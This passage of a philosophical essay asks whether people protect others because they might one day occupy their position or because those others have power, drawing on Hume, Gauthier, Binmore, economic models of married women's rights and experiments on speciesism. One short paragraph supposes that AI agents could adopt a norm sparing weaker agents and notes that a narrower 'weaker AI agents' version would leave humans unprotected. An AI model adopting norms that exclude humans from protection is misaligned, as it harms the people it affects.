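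Merely imagining oneself in another's position gives no self-interested reason either, and Barry suspects that it often adds nothing. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that we cannot accept bear-baiting because we would suffer horribly if we were bears. Barry replies that this adds nothing to the fact that bears suffer, which is enough to condemn the practice, and raises needless puzzles about whether a person could be a bear. In a footnote he quotes P. G. Wodehouse's Gussie Fink-Nottle, who envies the male newt its simple way of proposing. When Bertie Wooster objects that Madeline Bassett would not look at a newt, Gussie answers that she would if she were a female newt. Once he imagines them both as newts, his wish no longer has anything to do with him or Madeline.

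Despite Barry's criticism, imagining a change of places can help someone judge how badly off another person is. Binmore points out that nobody behind a veil of ignorance could choose anything without comparing lives, for example by asking whether it would be worse to be Adam with a fever or Eve with a broken leg. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a person's answers to such questions amount to a rate of exchange between Adam's welfare and Eve's. Imagining a change of places may also arouse sympathy, but a selfish person could make the comparison accurately and remain unmoved.

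### Disability, infancy and future generations

Sighted people who insure themselves against going blind also help those born blind, as long as their rule doesn't distinguish between the two groups. They have a further reason to cover blindness from birth if their own children or grandchildren might have it. Something similar holds for severe intellectual disability, since dementia or a head injury could leave one of them with many of the same needs.

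But not every rule includes people with lifelong disabilities. A contributory insurance scheme pays only those who worked and paid in before they fell ill. It protects its members fully against their own risks but leaves out anyone who was never able to work. Members who don't expect to have more children or grandchildren have no reason, as a matter of insurance, to object to this exclusion.

Adults were once infants but will never be infants again. Self-interested reasons can only concern what may still happen, so mutual insurance gives adults no reason to protect infants. Binmore reports that infanticide is common in the foraging societies that share food so equally. This is weak evidence that sharing is purely a form of insurance, because he says murder is common there too, and any adult could become a murder victim.

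Most infants receive care, and parental feeling explains much of it. Adults also have a self-interested reason to care for children who may support them in old age, but that reason favours children who are likely to survive and be useful. Adults may also pass on the care they once received out of gratitude. If they were purely self-interested, however, they would see that they had already had the benefit and could keep it without passing it on.

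Rawls wanted his theory to cover infants, and held that a capacity for a sense of justice is enough, even if the child has yet to develop it. In his view, those who could take part in the agreement if not for "fortuitous circumstances" have a claim to equal justice. Barry asks why a day-old infant should have a representative in the original position when a monkey or a dog does not. One possible answer is that the infant will normally become an adult who can keep agreements. But this shows only that the infant can come to occupy the adult's position, and insurance depends on whether the adult can come to occupy the infant's.

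Nobody alive today will occupy the position of people living two centuries from now. The young may live long enough to suffer from some of what we do to the planet, so they have a selfish interest in the next few decades. Beyond that, the main self-interested reason left is concern for descendants, which is self-interested only if their welfare counts as part of one's own. Relatedness halves with each generation. If everyone has two children, the number of descendants doubles with each generation, so the total stake suggested by Hamilton's rule stays the same, but each distant descendant counts for little.

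Richards accounts for future people by placing everyone who will ever live in the original position. That may be a reasonable way to work out what we owe them, but it does not make a living person any more likely to find himself in the year 2200. Rawls instead assumed that the parties, who all belong to one generation, care about their successors. Barry points out that this assumption has an odd result when combined with Rawls's separate view that cruelty to animals is wrong. If the present generation were indifferent to its remote successors, its only reason not to poison the planet for them would be that future animals would suffer too.

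### Wives, daughters and the votes of men

Nineteenth-century legislators in England and the United States expanded the rights of married women, though none of them expected to become a wife. Before 1830, a wife in either country could not own property, make contracts, keep her own earnings or obtain a divorce, and she had no parental rights over her legitimate children. By the end of the century, spouses had nearly equal rights in these matters. The legislators were men who answered only to male voters, and they made these changes decades before most women could vote. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, ask what men stood to gain from these reforms.

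They answer with a model in which each couple has equal numbers of sons and daughters. A husband's utility is

*U*<sub>m</sub> = log *c*<sub>m</sub> + σ log *c*<sub>f</sub> + δ log *n* + γ<sub>m</sub> × (average utility of his sons and daughters).

Here *c*<sub>m</sub> and *c*<sub>f</sub> are the husband's and the wife's consumption, and *n* is the number of children of each sex. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about his wife's consumption compared with his own. A wife's utility has the same form, but she gives more weight to her children's welfare, so γ<sub>f</sub> is greater than γ<sub>m</sub>. Under patriarchy the husband decides everything. Under what Doepke and Tertilt call empowerment, the spouses decide jointly, with equal weight. Men vote on which system will apply to everyone. Each man would most like his own wife to have no rights, but he has reasons to want rights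 for other men's wives, who will include his daughters.

In a society where parents do not educate their children, a man's only reason to share power is concern for his daughters. Doepke and Tertilt's numerical example sets σ at 0.66, γ<sub>m</sub> at 0.4 and γ<sub>f</sub> at 0.45. A husband who decides alone then takes about 60 percent of the couple's consumption, while joint decisions give each spouse half. Moving to joint decisions lowers a husband's utility from his own marriage by about 0.035 and raises a wife's by about 0.106, so each daughter gains about three times as much as each son loses. But because the man discounts his children's welfare, the gains to all his descendants together are worth only about 0.025 to him. This is less than his own loss, so he votes to keep patriarchy. With the same values for γ, he would vote for equal rights only if σ were below about 0.1. A man who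 cared that little about his wife would leave her almost nothing, and would have good reason to fear that his daughters' husbands would treat them the same way.

Doepke and Tertilt also conclude that this motive is unlikely to be strong. Men had daughters for thousands of years without giving married women many rights, so the model has to include something that changed in the nineteenth century.

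They argue that it was the growing value of education. Since mothers in the model care more about their children's welfare, joint decisions lead couples to have fewer children and educate them better. Men want this in other families because their sons-in-law would otherwise give their grandchildren less education than they would like, and because their own children will marry the children of those families. In the numerical example, the return to education rises steadily, parents start to educate their children in the fourth period, and men vote for equal rights in the sixth.

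This result depends on the marriage market. When Doepke and Tertilt remove its effect from the model, a high return to education no longer leads men to share power. Even a father with only sons would have a marriage-market motive to share power, since he would want well-educated daughters-in-law. Men in the model therefore have a self-interested reason to protect a position they could never enter, but their vote depends more on whom their children will marry than on the chance that a daughter will need protection from her husband.

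The historical record is consistent with the theory. In the United States, the average number of children per woman fell from almost seven to about 3.5 during the nineteenth century, and primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all by 1900. In public debates about women's rights, the emphasis moved from the rights of men to the needs of children. But much else changed in the same period, including the strength of the women's movement, which many historians credit with the reforms.

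Researchers have also studied directly whether daughters change their parents' politics. Among parents with the same number of children, chance largely determines who has more girls, so differences in their views may be due to the girls themselves. Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, found that each daughter made members of the US Congress more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote* reports the difference using the National Organization for Women's 100-point ratings of legislators' votes. Among House members with two children, those with one daughter scored nine points higher on average than those with two sons, and those with two daughters scored another 18 points higher.

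Later evidence that daughters change their parents' politics is much weaker. In *Does the gender of offspring affect parental political orientation?* (2016), Lee and Conley noted that earlier studies contradicted each other, with daughters apparently moving parents left in Britain and right in the United States. They found no effect across thirty-six countries, and considered whether journals' preference for positive findings might explain the earlier results. In *Daughters Do Not Affect Political Beliefs in a New Democracy* (2022), Clayton, de Kadt and Dumas compared South African parents whose first child was a girl with those whose first child was a boy, and found no difference in attitudes to women's rights or in party support. Eleven of the fourteen earlier studies they list found that daughters made parents more liberal or feminist, but one of the exceptions, by Costa and colleagues,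 concerned US representatives, the kind of politician in whom Washington had found the effect.

Clayton and colleagues suggest that daughters may change their parents' views only where women have real opportunities. This would fit their own result, but it seems to conflict with a recent Japanese study described in *The first-daughter effect* (Dolan, 2026). The study found that fathers whose first child was a girl held more egalitarian views about gender roles, even though inequality between the sexes remains widespread in Japan.

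The best evidence about the general public comes from *Does having daughters affect political preferences?* (Yang, Johannesson and colleagues, 2026), which combined surveys of 156,236 people in 39 countries and used a method of analysis fixed in advance. Having daughters increased support for gender equality by only 2.6 percent of a standard deviation, about enough to move someone from the middle of the population to a point where 51 percent of people are less supportive. It had no detectable effect on whether people placed themselves on the left or the right. Legislators might respond more strongly than the public, but this is uncertain because the American results conflict.

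Even the small effect may not come from parents protecting a family interest. Washington treats her finding as an example of children influencing their parents, who might learn from daughters what women's lives are like. Yang and colleagues also found that daughters slightly increased support for homosexual rights. It is hard to see why a daughter would give her parents more of a stake in those rights than a son would, so a general change of outlook seems at least as likely an explanation as a wish to protect the child's interests.

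### Which description a norm uses

A free man in ancient Athens could become a slave but not a slave born abroad, so whether he could occupy a slave's position depends on how one describes it. Greeks could easily use the narrower description. Binmore notes that even Aristotle thought barbarians were natural slaves.

One can describe any position more narrowly or more widely in this way. "Hungry" covers nearly everyone at some time, "hungry and born on the other side of the river" covers only some people, and "able to suffer" covers animals too. If one may choose the description after seeing how people are treated, premise 2 can explain any treatment. When masters treat foreign slaves well, one can say that the masters might become slaves, and when they treat them badly, one can say that the masters could never become foreigners. The argument therefore needs an independent account of which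 description a norm uses.

Self-interest partly explains which exceptions a rule keeps. Members would each like a rule that covers every misfortune they might suffer and nothing else, but they have to agree on it with others. In Doepke and Tertilt's model, each man would like rights for every wife except his own, but he can't get other men to accept a law with that exception, because "every wife except mine" means something different for each of them. The need for agreement rules out such personal exceptions but not "Athenians only" or "humans only", because those words refer to the same beings for every member and leave each member fully covered. So bargaining among self-interested members tends to remove the exceptions that would harm other members and leave the ones that harm outsiders.

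Sometimes, however, a rule that protects only members would not protect them where they most need it. If Seneca's reader were captured abroad, his treatment would depend on foreign masters, and a rule among Romans about Roman slaves would not help him. If foreigners knew how Romans treated their captives and responded by treating Roman captives the same way, Romans would have a reason to treat all captives mildly, wherever they were born, and "captive" would be the useful description of the people the rule should protect.

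Norms also depend on what people can notice and learn. Members of the insurance pool who cannot tell lasting hunger from temporary hunger have to use a rule about hunger in general. In his reply to Binmore's lecture, Sugden suggested that conventions spread between situations by analogy. If so, a norm's reach depends partly on which cases seem alike to the people who keep it, and they may see a likeness that their interests give them no reason to see. Binmore predicts that working fairness norms everywhere vary in the same way with need, ability, effort and social status. Almost any living thing could be in need, but a group that ranks people by birth can make birth count through status.

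We can find out which description a group uses by looking at cases that fit one description but not the other. If neighbours punish a master for starving a native slave but not for starving a foreign one, their norm covers natives, whatever words they use for it. If they punish him equally in both cases, their norm covers slaves in general, but we still don't know whether they keep it because they fear slavery themselves or because they pity slaves.

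The description matters just as much for AI agents. An AI agent could never become human, but it might one day face a stronger system and be the weaker party. A norm among AI agents of sparing "weaker agents" would cover humans. Narrowing it to "weaker AI agents" would exclude humans without reducing any AI agent's protection.

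## Whether exclusion comes from fixed positions or from lack of power

According to premise 2, a pig lacks protection because no farmer will ever be a pig. A much older explanation is that the pig is powerless. It can't hurt the farmer or bargain with him, so he loses nothing by treating it badly. On this view, the pig would still lack protection even if farmers sometimes turned into pigs. Both explanations fit the pig equally well, so premise 3 is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it first appears.

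### From Epicurus to Gauthier

In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus described justice as an agreement between people neither to harm nor be harmed. He concluded that there is no justice or injustice with animals that cannot make such agreements, or with tribes that "either could not or would not form mutual covenants". A tribe that refused an agreement might be very strong, so Epicurus excluded those without an agreement rather than the weak as such. He also thought that a law stops being just once it is no longer useful in people's dealings with each other.

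Thomas Hobbes put more weight on danger. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else and to want peace. He thought covenants with animals were impossible, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept a transfer of rights.

Hobbes also imagined a "Fool" who breaks his agreements whenever he would benefit, especially when the gain would let him disregard other people's power. Hobbes replied that such a man needs allies, and nobody would knowingly keep an ally who breaks his word. That is a good reply to most people, but not to someone strong enough to do without allies.

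David Hume counted rough equality of strength, along with moderate scarcity and limited generosity, among the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions under which rules of justice are useful. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to resist and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we wanted. He adds that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals.

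Hume's creatures are rational, so they could presumably understand an agreement. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their low status. But they cannot make the stronger party suffer for mistreating them, so they can only hope for gentle treatment. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this is a poor safeguard. Hume thought people could feel for any creature that feels, but seldom acted on it outside their own circle.

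David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) presents the modern version. Gauthier asks what constraints self-interested people would accept in a bargain if they knew who they were and what each of them could contribute. They accept constraints because others will cooperate only with people who do. Nobody gains by accepting constraints towards a being that has nothing to offer, and Gauthier acknowledges that this excludes animals and people born with severe disabilities. He also concedes that people with much better technology can often impose terms that his principles of fair bargaining would rule out, and that the weaker side may do best to give in.

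Eggers observes in *Applied ethics* that Gauthier need not exclude everyone who cannot actually consent, because the bargain is hypothetical. Epicurus cared whether a being can make a covenant, but Gauthier cares whether cooperating with it is beneficial. Some philosophers think this standard is less harsh than it looks. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a theory like Gauthier's can justify decent treatment for many animals.

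Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and they do not imagine changing places. His theory still excludes animals much as premise 2 does, so premise 2 is not needed to explain why people neglect animals.

### Barry's use of Hume

Barry suggests reading Hume's circumstances of justice as an account of when moral constraints actually restrain people. He thinks they have "impressive explanatory power" when read this way. On his account, they explain why victors killed, raped and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and why humans treat other animals as they do.

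He rejects them as an account of what justice is. He thinks a bargain that benefits everyone who makes it may still be indefensible from an impartial point of view, and that an impartial agreement could take account of animals too. This distinction helps with an objection that Thomas Reid made to Hume in the eighteenth century. Reid said that justice would not be useless in Hume's example, because it would be extremely useful to the defenceless creatures. The objection is strong if Hume is telling us what we owe the creatures, but it does not affect his explanation, since a rule survives only if the people strong enough to break it have some reason to keep it.

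Hume wrote that the Europeans' great superiority over the American Indians "tempted" them to imagine that they stood to the Indians as humans stand to animals, and so to throw off all restraints of justice. In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Taylor (2014) reports that Barry asked why Hume said only "tempted", since on Hume's theory the settlers really were above justice in their dealings with the Indians. Taylor sides with Gerald Postema, who thinks Hume was describing a terrible misjudgement. On this reading, a people is owed justice if it can make others feel its resentment, even if it cannot resist by force. Making resentment felt partly means being able to hold others to what one expects of them.

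This makes Hume more humane but his theory worse at explaining what happened. The Indians could resent their treatment, and settlers destroyed their societies anyway. For the power explanation to be informative, "power" has to mean the ability to make people worse off for mistreating you. If it also includes the ability to arouse sympathy, we can say after the fact that any well-treated being had power, just as we can always find a description under which we could occupy its position.

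Of Barry's three examples, only that of victors in war helps decide between power and position. No settler was going to become an Aboriginal Australian, and no human becomes an animal, so either explanation fits those cases. Victors, however, may lose the next war. If the chance of changing places were enough to produce restraint, they should have been much gentler with the people they defeated. The power explanation fits this case better, although victors may also have believed that they would never lose, or that showing mercy would not earn them any later.

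### Four cases

The two explanations are easier to compare when cases vary in both respects.

| | Can retaliate | Cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **We could enter the position** | Fellow citizens: both explanations predict protection | People with dementia: position predicts protection, power predicts neglect |
| **We could not enter the position** | A rival great power: power predicts restraint, position gives no reason for it | Farmed animals: both explanations predict neglect |

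States restrain themselves towards powerful rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war for four decades and signed treaties limiting their weapons, though neither was going to become the other. Fear of retaliation explains this well. Hume similarly thought that armies keep the laws of war because both sides benefit, and that a nation whose enemy ignored those laws would have to abandon them too. He also thought that rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people find more to gain from dealing with each other.

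Either superpower might have become the weaker one, which may have given both a reason to support rules that protect weaker states. But two states that were certain to remain equally strong would still have had reason not to attack each other. Premise 2 is consistent with this because it rules out only one reason for restraint. The broader claim that people spare only those whose position they could occupy would be wrong.

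Dementia is the opposite case. People with advanced dementia cannot retaliate, return a favour or keep an agreement, and they will not recover. Many countries nevertheless pay for their care and punish those who abuse them. The position explanation can account for this, since almost anyone who lives long enough risks developing dementia. *Universalism, Vulnerability, and Egalitarianism* (Lowry, 2018) discusses Jerome Bickenbach's defence of the view that disability in general is "a universal human trait", not something that happens only to some people. His claim is about what it means to be human, but for dementia it also comes close to describing everyone's prospects.

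People with dementia have some indirect power, because relatives can complain and older voters can punish a government. A defender of the power explanation might point to this, but it doesn't explain why those voters care. If they want good care because they may soon need it themselves, their own risk motivates them to use their power to enforce the rule. The same question arises if care is owed for past contributions. A woman who paid taxes for forty years may have earned her care, but once she is helpless someone else has to insist that she gets it, and the people with the clearest self-interested reason to insist are those who have been paying in too.

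On Zagorac's reading of Hume, members of the stronger group who become vulnerable keep their claim to justice because their vulnerability, unlike that of Hume's imagined creatures, is not inherent. Strength alone cannot justify treating them differently from the creatures, since a man with advanced dementia may be just as unable to resist. But the strong could end up like him, which would at least explain why they draw the distinction.

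A society based purely on mutual advantage could also look after people who can give nothing back. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf devised a game in which aid to such people is a stable convention. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* replies that the convention does not benefit everyone who keeps it, and so creates duties of humanity rather than of justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that protection is possible under such a theory but finds no guarantee of it. The power explanation therefore implies only that any protection people with dementia have will be insecure, not that they will suffer neglect.

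Position seems to explain the protection of people with dementia slightly better than power does. But love and pity would also lead people to care for the old, and countries that protect people with dementia usually also protect people with severe disabilities from birth, whose position no adult can enter. Like people with dementia, Roman slaves had little power, and a free Roman might one day join them, yet Seneca's complaints show how badly their masters treated them. The difference may be in who would enforce a rule protecting them. People who develop dementia usually remain among the neighbours and officials whose rule they supported when they were well, while a Roman captured abroad would be among foreigners who had never agreed to it.

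### Why Binmore needs both

Binmore combines the two explanations. The foragers in his account agree to share because either may come home hungry, so their agreement depends on position. He also thinks fairness can only balance people's power, not replace it, and he quotes Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words.

His Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, can show how the two are related. Suppose Eve can no longer cheat. Adam then gets 3 by cheating and 2 by cooperating, so an arrangement has to give him at least 3 to be stable in the folk theorem's sense. He therefore cheats every time, and Eve gets nothing. When she could still cheat, she could hold him down to 1, and an arrangement that gave them 2 each was stable. Eve has become one of Hume's creatures, and because only one stable arrangement is left, fairness can no longer be used to choose between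 arrangements.

Now suppose that a coin toss before each meeting decides which of them is unable to cheat. If the stronger one always cooperates, both get 2 every time. If the stronger one always cheats, each gets 3 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1.5. By cheating today, a player gains 1 but loses an average of 0.5 at every later meeting. Both players will therefore cooperate if they value a payoff at the next meeting at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff today. But if Adam were the weaker one at no more than a third of their meetings, he would cheat however patient he was.

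In this version Adam spares Eve when she is powerless because at some later meeting she will be strong and he will be weak. Among Binmore's foragers, too, the one who is hungry today will have food to give or withhold on another day. When people regularly change places, those who are weak now will have power later, so it is hard to tell whether exclusion comes from fixed positions or from lack of power. The two explanations can be distinguished when someone enters a weak position and never leaves it. Any protection then has to come from third parties, who may want the rule kept because they could end up in that position themselves.

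Power also affects what people consider fair, because it shapes the social indices in Binmore's theory. He doubts that anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in the ancient world, and he advises reformers to work with whatever levers of power they have. On his theory, then, the chance of changing places may lead people to protect the weak, but it does not make them count the weak as equals.

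### Evidence that would separate them

To show that fixed positions matter on their own, researchers would need to compare beings who are equally powerless but differ in whether the people who make the rules could join them. They could ask adults how much they would pay towards care for dementia and towards care for severe intellectual disability from birth. People who expect no more children or grandchildren have a reason to insure only against dementia, while people who still expect to have children have some reason to insure against both. If the gap in support between the two kinds of care were much wider in the first group, neither pity nor gratitude for the work that old people once did would easily explain the difference.

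A change in risk would be even better evidence. When a test shows someone that he will never develop an inherited disease, the people who have the disease lose no power. If those who test clear then become less willing to pay for the care of the sick, the most likely cause is that they no longer share the risk. If their support stays the same, it probably never depended on their need for insurance. The opposite case would be a group that outsiders cannot join but that gains power, for instance by acquiring weapons. If outsiders then treated it better, that would be good evidence that power matters, though positions might matter too.

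An experiment could vary both whether players know their positions and whether the weak have power. Players would vote on how much the strong must leave to the weak, some before learning their role and others after. In half of the groups, the weak players could destroy some of the strong players' earnings. Suppose strong players who knew their role voted for much less protection than players who did not yet know theirs, even in groups where the weak could destroy nothing. The risk of being weak must then have influenced the votes of those who did not know their role. Few people would find this surprising, however, and it would not establish that the same motive explains how people treat pigs, because no experiment can give a farmer a real chance of becoming a pig.

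## Indifference to animals as a test of the explanation

People slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The count excludes some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* puts the daily toll at about 900,000 cows, 3.8 million pigs and more than 200 million chickens. Nobody knows how many fish are killed, but estimates in BusinessDay range from 211 million to 339 million a day for farmed fish alone. The food news site Green Queen reports an estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, about 23 billion at any one time.

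The law does little to restrain this. In an essay for the *Animal Law Review*, Julie Hilden calls for a "sweeping re-evaluation" of the legal status of animals as "mere property". Owners must still obey cruelty laws, but many American states exempt customary farming practices from them, and the US Department of Agriculture does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to chickens.

According to premise 3, people neglect animals because they can never become animals. People do protect animals very little, but this is poor evidence for the premise, because the explanation from power predicts the same thing, and so does the fact that people like meat and want it cheap. Two other predictions test the premise better. People should protect a pig no better than a shrimp, no matter how much more the pig can suffer, because their chance of becoming either is zero. And people who believe they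 could become animals should treat them better than people who don't.

### Belief in rebirth as an animal

A villager who expects to be reborn as a pig thinks he could enter the pig's position, but pigs in his village have no more power than pigs elsewhere. If he treats them better because of that expectation, then believing he could occupy their position affects how he treats them, independently of their power. The belief need not be true, since people act on the risks they think they face.

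The most famous ancient example is Pythagoras, who taught in the sixth century BC that souls pass between humans and animals. His followers had a reputation for avoiding meat, though ancient writers disagreed about how strict they were. In a poem by his contemporary Xenophanes, Pythagoras tells a man to stop beating a puppy because he has recognised the soul of a friend in its yelping. His motive is closer to concern for kin than to insurance, because he speaks up for the puppy as a former friend and would have had the same reason if he had never expected to be reborn himself.

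Indian religions give other reasons to spare animals. India Currents' *Dr Doolittle Style* quotes the ecologist Ranchor Prime, who says of animals and humans that "spiritually, they are equal because they are all coverings for the soul." He is appealing to likeness, as Seneca did when he remarked that slaves come from the same stock as their masters. Jains practise *ahimsa*, or non-violence, by not eating meat and by trying not to harm any creature with a soul. Many believers also think that harming an animal leads to a worse rebirth through karma. That gives them a self-interested reason to spare animals, but it works as a penalty, and the prospect of a wretched human life would deter them just as well. Where the penalty is rebirth as an animal, a man confident of his own virtue may expect to escape it, and then he has no need to insure himself against being treated badly as an animal.

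Rebirth gives even a firm believer a rather weak insurance motive, because the benefit comes only after death. If he expects to live another forty years and values a payoff one year away at 90 percent of the same payoff today, he values a benefit at the start of his next life at only 1.5 percent of its size. At 99 percent, he would value it at 67 percent. He also has to believe that his restraint today will help the custom last until he needs it. If he is reborn as a pig, nobody will know how he treated his own pigs, although his neighbours can punish him for beating them during his present life.

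The survey evidence does not fit the prediction well. Pew Research Center (2021) found that only 40 percent of Hindus in India say they believe in reincarnation, along with 23 percent of Jains and 18 percent of Buddhists and Sikhs. Yet Jains are the strictest about meat, and the great majority don't eat it. Most Jains who abstain must therefore do so without professing belief in rebirth, while Hindus, who profess it nearly twice as often, are much more likely to eat meat. Belief in karma doesn't explain the pattern either. Pew found that 77 percent of both Hindus and Muslims in India believe in karma, but most of the Muslims eat meat.

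People may keep a custom long after they stop believing the doctrine behind it, so the belief could still have mattered when the custom began. But the principle of non-violence, family habit and the wish to set one's community apart could each have produced the same custom. Many Buddhists in Thailand and Sri Lanka also eat meat, although rebirth as an animal is ordinary doctrine there.

Hamilton (2000), in *Eating Ethically*, reports on a survey of vegetarians around Reading in England, where few people inherit the practice from their parents. He found that reincarnation was one of the quasi-religious themes in ethical vegetarianism, along with reverence for life and the rejection of domination. It isn't clear whether belief in reincarnation leads to vegetarianism or follows from it, since someone who already refuses to kill animals may be drawn to the idea that they have human souls.

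A better test would compare people of the same religion, caste and region who differ in whether they expect to come back as animals. The Pew question is too broad for this because it covers reincarnation in general. On the evidence so far, belief in rebirth may somewhat increase people's regard for animals, but teachings about non-violence seem to matter more.

### Experiments on whose life comes first

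Psychologists have studied how people weigh humans against animals, mostly under the name *speciesism*, the practice of giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, each of which could spare one individual a day of suffering for $10. The researchers then gave away real money in the same proportions. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals. They gave 72 to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, and 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs.

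Caviola and colleagues take the choice of disabled humans over chimpanzees as a sign of speciesism, since participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent and not clearly less able to suffer. Insurance could also explain this choice, because an accident could leave any participant severely disabled, but none of them could become a chimpanzee. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection than animals even when the humans cannot suffer. Insurance could explain this too, since anyone might fall into a permanent coma. But nobody can become a dog or a pig, so insurance cannot explain the dogs' advantage over the pigs, or the 32 points that people gave to animals when they could have given everything to humans.

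In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of species from that of mental ability. They asked 250 Americans who should be treated when a human and a chimpanzee both had a fatal disease and there was only enough medicine for one. Some of the humans and chimpanzees had very limited minds and others had some language and could make simple plans, but all could feel pain equally. When both had the higher level of ability, 78 percent of participants chose the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66 percent chose the human and 14 percent the chimpanzee. In a second experiment, participants considered imaginary chimpanzees with enhanced minds, some well beyond the human level. When the chimpanzee was more able than the human, 53 percent chose the human and 29 percent the chimpanzee.

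In later experiments in the series, many participants thought that members of every species should put their own kind first. Insurance would explain this view, since a chimpanzee can only ever have a chimpanzee's needs. So would simple loyalty to one's group, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Some participants went further and ranked humans above other species regardless of which species was choosing, which neither insurance nor loyalty explains.

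The prediction that people won't distinguish among animals is poorly supported. In the first experiment, when participants chose between saving two chimpanzees who could suffer equally, 48 percent preferred the one with the more advanced mind, and nearly all the others said it was equally right to save either. Only 32 percent preferred the more advanced mind when the choice was between two humans. People do seem to distinguish among animals, but more by intelligence and likeability than by capacity to suffer.

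People also adjust their view of what animals feel. Earlier research reviewed by Caviola and colleagues found that people attribute less capacity for suffering to animals they classify as food, and deny animals' minds more readily when they have just eaten meat or expect to eat it soon. In the medicine experiment, Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 participants who rated the chimpanzees' minds below those of the matching humans after reading that the two were exactly the same. This is awkward for premise 3, because people who had no reason to spare animals would not need to persuade themselves that animals feel little. They seem instead to have some sympathy for animals, which they have to overcome in order to eat them.

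Individual differences are a further problem for the explanation, because nobody in these studies could become a pig, yet they differed a great deal in how much they cared about pigs. In another of the 2018 studies, with 242 participants, scores on a speciesism scale had a correlation of −0.46 with a measure of sympathetic concern for other people. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) The correlation with support for hierarchy between social groups was 0.42, with sexism 0.41 and with racism 0.32. Support for hierarchy accounted for most of the link with racism and part of the link with sexism. People could show all these patterns without working out whose position they might one day occupy.

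The donation study also measured how readily people take another's point of view. This had no significant relation to speciesism (−0.09), while sympathetic concern again had a modest one (−0.26). If people came to care about animals mainly by imagining themselves in the animals' place, we would expect perspective-taking to have a stronger relation to speciesism. However, the questions were about seeing things from other people's point of view, and someone may be good at that without ever trying to take an animal's.

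In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human rather than one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog rather than one human | 28% | 8% |
| One human rather than one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig rather than one human | 18% | 3% |

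When the choice was between saving a boat with 100 dogs and a boat with one human, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs and 61 percent of the adults saved the human. Children and adults gave similar ratings of each species' intelligence and capacity to feel, so beliefs about animals' minds can't explain their different choices. A smaller study asked what a man who always does the right thing would choose and found similar results, which suggests that the children were not just reporting which animals they liked.

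Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, then checked whether children just care less about intelligence. They told 152 children and 155 adults in the United States and Spain a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever. They scored each answer from −1 for saving the person to 1 for saving the monkey. When a clever person and an equally clever monkey were in danger, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. In Spain the averages were −0.60 and −0.18. Children therefore give less weight to species itself. Adults still cared considerably about the monkeys, however. When there were five clever monkeys and one clever person, Spanish adults slightly favoured the monkeys, averaging 0.16, and did not differ significantly from the children.

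These are imaginary emergencies, and the samples are from Western countries. Speciesism may also not rise steadily with age. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, a study of about 200 people, found that adolescents were more speciesist than children but that adults did not differ significantly from children. Still, *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarians on their own initiative, lists five earlier papers in which children were generally less speciesist than adults.

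A six-year-old is no more likely than her parents to turn into a dog. If being unable to become an animal were enough to make people indifferent to animals, she should be as indifferent as they are. A defender of premise 3 can reply that she has not yet learned her society's norms, which put humans first because they began as insurance among humans. That is possible, but the defender must then accept that children care about animals before they learn any such norm, and that adults have to learn their indifference. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn it as they discover how animals are used. Insurance can still explain part of the result. Anyone who could end up as a farm animal would have a strong reason to object to profitable farming, and no human has that reason. But this explains only why one restraint on farming is missing. Profit, habit and distance from the animals explain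 the rest, and they would have much less to overcome if people did not start out sympathetic.

### Why people protect pets and punish cruelty

In one study, 90 percent of participants felt a moral obligation to care for the welfare of dogs and 51 percent felt one towards pigs, according to TABLE, a forum for debate about food systems. Insurance gives no reason for either obligation or for the difference between dogs and pigs.

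Sympathy is the obvious explanation for why people care about pets. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people favoured dogs over other animals more strongly when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. They suggest that people who deliberate give roughly equal status to dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs. Familiarity also seems to matter. In the first study by Wilks and colleagues, children who spent time with dogs leaned slightly towards saving dogs over humans, while other children leaned towards saving humans. Spending time with dogs may have made children care more about them, or families that like animals may be more likely to have dogs.

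Ownership also protects animals, but only from people who don't own them. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out that if a dog is protected only as property, its owner may batter it as freely as he may batter his car. Cruelty laws today restrain owners as well as strangers, so they must have some further purpose.

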